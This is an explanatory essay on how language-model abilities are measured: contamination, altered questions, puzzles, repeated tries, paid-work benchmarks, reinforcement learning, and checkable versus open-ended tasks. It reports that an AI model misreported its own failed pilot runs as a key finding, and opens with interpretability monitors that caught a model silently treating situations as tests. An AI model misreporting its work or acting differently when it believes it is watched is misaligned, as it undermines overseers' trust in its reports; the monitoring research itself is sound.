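A model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches an answer. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who want to catch unwanted behaviour therefore need a way to read a model's internal activity directly, even if they can't explain all of it.

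Translating that activity into ordinary language is proving easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one method, which uses two copies of a language model. One copy turns a list of internal values into a short text, and the other is trained to rebuild the values from the text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the values.

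When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these texts revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers had to confirm the cases by other methods, because the training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward true statements. Like a probe, a text can also describe information that the model has but doesn't use. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

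## Tests of how far learned abilities reach

Few outsiders can look inside the leading models, but anyone can test them by asking questions. A model that has only memorized old answers should fail on questions written after its training ended and on old questions with changed details. Repeating a question helps distinguish a reliable ability from a lucky answer. Tasks from paid and professional work provide a further check because people did not create them to test machines.

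### When test questions leak into training

Test questions sometimes end up in a model's training text, which researchers call contamination. This can happen without cheating, because developers collect text from the web, where people post test questions and discuss the answers. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a test and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score 60%, with 20 points from memory and 40 from solving half of the rest, but no one can tell from the score alone how many points came from memory.

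Developers search their training text for copies of test questions, but the search can miss translations and rewordings, so writing new questions is safer. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of smaller models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models scored about the same on both sets. The models whose scores dropped most also tended to predict the wording of the old questions especially well, as one would expect if they had memorised some of them.

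SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, is exposed to the same problem because its bugs come from public projects and the fixes are online. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that contamination and badly designed tests had made it a poor measure of the leading models (Baker 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). Contamination raises scores, while some tests lower them by rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write a test to check one particular change, so the test can reject a different change that works just as well.

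A new game offers a similar check. Models have learned a lot about *Slay the Spire*, a deck-building strategy game that is nearly ten years old. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the game's hardest setting and 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026. The best human players win about 85% and 95%, respectively. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't show that Astra plays the sequel better, but knowledge of the original can't account for all of its success there.

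### Changing the numbers in a question

Researchers can also keep a known problem and change its details. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Almost every model scored lower on average on the new versions than on the originals. The drop ranged from a fraction of a point for GPT-4o to about nine points for one small model. Scores also varied between the 50 versions, by 12 points or more for some models.

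That variation is weaker evidence than it seems, because luck alone can spread scores widely. If a model has an 85% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score will typically differ from 85% by about 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will be about 16 points apart. Desi Ivanova and colleagues made this objection in 2025, and added that the new numbers were often larger, which made the calculations harder. The drop in average scores is harder to dismiss as luck, but it was small for the best models.

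A harder version of the test added a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The problem adds that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Oliver has 190 kiwis, but several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the best models at the time, lost about 17 points on such problems, and the worst model lost about 65. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

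The kiwi mistake looks like imitation, because school problems rarely include a number that the pupil shouldn't use, but a pupil might subtract the five for the same reason. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people and models on everyday reasoning questions and finds that they share many mistakes. Inattention doesn't fully explain people's mistakes, since those who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again when they saw it later. So a mistake of this kind is weak evidence that a model has only memorised, unless we would conclude the same about people.

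### Puzzles of increasing length

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, used puzzles that they could make harder step by step without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take seven moves and ten take 1,023.

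"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without long reasoning. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models wrote less, though they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

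Alex Lawsen replied within days, naming Claude Opus as co-author. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs of people cannot all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, yet the scoring counted each model's answer as a failure. He also argued that the long Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that models could write a short program to solve the puzzle even for 15 discs.

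The reply explains some of the failures. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi solution needs more than 300,000 tokens, and the models were limited to 64,000. But a ten-disc solution needs only about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size. They also failed river-crossing puzzles with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates many sudden gains in ability, and it probably exaggerates this collapse too. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time. This is a good reason to measure how often a model succeeds as well as whether it can, though the scoring doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

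### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variations that need the same skill. The models had no tools and answered each question six times.

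The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six to each question would all be right, for all four questions in a group. If a model gets one question right five times out of six, that question alone cuts its score for the group to a third. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

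| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right | Expected if every answer had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The last column shows the single-try rate raised to the 16th power, which is how often a model would get a question right on all 16 tries if every question were equally hard for it. All four models do much better than that because their mistakes cluster on a few questions. The pattern is clearest in GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time, so asking it again rarely helps.

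The mistakes don't seem to come from missing skills, though. When one of the top 12 models makes a mistake in a group of four questions, it usually misses only one and gets the other three right all six times. The original questions and their variations are about equally hard, so the models aren't relying on one particular wording. Different models tend to fail on the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation. That variation accounted for 78 failures, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

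Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, account for 73% of the wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which sorted the mistakes by cause, was one of the models tested, but Gemini 4 Carbon sorted them again and put the share at 72%. More reasoning barely helps a model that has misread a picture. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual tasks.

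The exam also shows that current models still have some of the weakness that *GSM-Symbolic* tested. In 8% of wrong answers, or less than 1% of all the answers the 18 models gave, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the question as written. The rate on altered puzzles alone must be higher, since most of the exam consists of other questions, but current models clearly make this mistake much less often than they answer correctly.

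"Easy" needs some qualification. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during the writing, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper and were right 91% of the time. That is below the best models' score on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody tested the people's consistency on 16 questions in a row. If each answer had an independent 91% chance of being right, they would get all 16 right about a fifth of the time, though people's mistakes probably cluster too.

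People and models find different things hard. The people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which was among the models' weakest tasks. Although a person's score on a reasoning test is a fair guide to whether they can count objects, a model's score is not.

### Paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

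This is some of the best evidence that the models' abilities extend beyond exams. The projects are varied, and people judge the results, many of which are pictures, videos or designs that no program can mark. A client would still have to reject or repair more than half of what the best model delivers.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. Each model got one attempt at each task, with about the information a new employee would have. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes.

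In one failure of judgement, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The models Epoch tested did better at coding and data analysis. Epoch had to drop one charting task because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that task in its daily work.

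A second trial, with newer models, followed on 17 November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index. The trial covered only one small research workplace, so a firm with more routine work might find more tasks to give the models.

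Software allows a closer comparison, because the same work can be both tested automatically and reviewed by a person. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests.

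The figure of one half already allows for disagreement among maintainers. METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR scored the models relative to that rate. Some of the models' rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the bug. The models had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the figure probably overstates the problem for current models.

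### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Repeated tries are also central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Because this training builds on attempts that succeed, it may only make a model more likely to do things the base model could already do.

Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving base models and their trained versions many tries at the same problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did far better on one try, but with dozens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and often overtook them.

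A model that rarely solves a problem can still be likely to solve it at least once in many tries. If it has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 0.1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success is still about 23%.

Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one try. It will solve about one of them if it gets one try at each, and about 92 if it gets 256. Now suppose that training raises the chance to 80% on 70 of the problems, but makes the model rely so heavily on the methods that work there that it never solves the other 30. The trained model will solve about 56 problems with one try at each, and at most 70 however many tries it gets. Training has made the model much more useful but has narrowed the range of problems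 it can solve.

Lucky guesses complicate the comparison in mathematics, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In a 2025 study, Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also right. On some tests, the trained models then stayed ahead no matter how many tries both groups had. Guessing is less of a concern for the programming results, because a program rarely passes a good set of tests by chance.

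Longer training produced stronger counterevidence. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the trained model often succeeded where the starting model failed however many tries it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found.

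Sun and colleagues reported an even clearer case the same year, using families of programming problems that a model never solved in 128 tries. A right-or-wrong reward is useless on such problems because every attempt scores zero, which leaves no better attempts to reinforce. The researchers first gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, then switched to the strict reward. After a long stretch with almost no success, the model's score rose steeply.

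Reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least in small models, and Yue and colleagues' result is common when training is short or the reward is too sparse. It is harder to tell whether their result is typical of the leading models, because companies don't release the base models outsiders would need for the comparison.

The evidence from 2026 is indirect. Ivanov found that open models became much more capable at the same pretraining loss, which shows that later training matters a great deal. But benchmark scores mostly reflect a single try, so they can't separate new abilities from old ones that have become more reliable. The year's mathematical proofs can't have been merely recalled from stored answers, though each step may still have been one that a base model could occasionally produce.

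That possibility hardly matters for long tasks. If a proof has 1,000 steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish it about once in 10⁴⁶ tries, which is more tries than any amount of computing could supply. At 99.9% per step, it will finish on 37% of tries. Real models can go back and correct mistakes, so the true numbers are less extreme. Still, a training method that only made single steps more reliable would let a model prove things its base model never could.

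### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers, so models might fall behind on other tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think this is happening and describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that scores on verifiable tasks can be used to predict when AI will be able to do AI research by itself.

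Their main evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so no model could have read the answers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

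The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had proposed ideas much like the original authors', then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers it had to consult pointed out many of the faults, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It finished each project with more than half of its model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

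The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though faults like these are hard to explain as a matter of taste. The bigger limits are that the test covered only two papers and that stronger models have since replaced both models tested. Narayanan himself has written that the weaknesses could be overcome soon.

Epoch's trials also found that models are worse at open-ended work. But showing that the gap is growing requires measuring it on the same tasks at two dates, which neither Epoch's trials nor the research experiment did. METR's study of code changes did look at a trend, and found that the share of changes maintainers would accept rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference shrinks to about four points, well within the margin of error, if one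 counts only models that were the best when released.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, objects that people confuse models being worse at a task with models improving slowly at it. He found almost no kinds of task on which progress was slow. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. On a test of rating philosophical arguments, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued.

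Rising sales of partly AI-written books, one of Todd's weaker examples, are little evidence that the books are good. TasteVal, a test of how well models choose experiments, is closer to what Kapoor and colleagues have in mind. On that test, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task. But each task has a number to improve, so the model doesn't have to decide what is worth finding out, which the agent in the two research projects did badly. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

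The *Remote Labor Index* is harder to reconcile with a widening gap between AI performance on checkable and open-ended work. People judge the work, few of the projects have a single right answer, and the best score rose sixteenfold in 13 months. The gap is real and large, but on present evidence, progress on open-ended work is more likely to be delayed than to be falling further behind. Original research could be an exception, since the projects in the index come with a brief from a client who knows what the result should be. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research test regularly with newer models, which would provide a later result to compare with the first.
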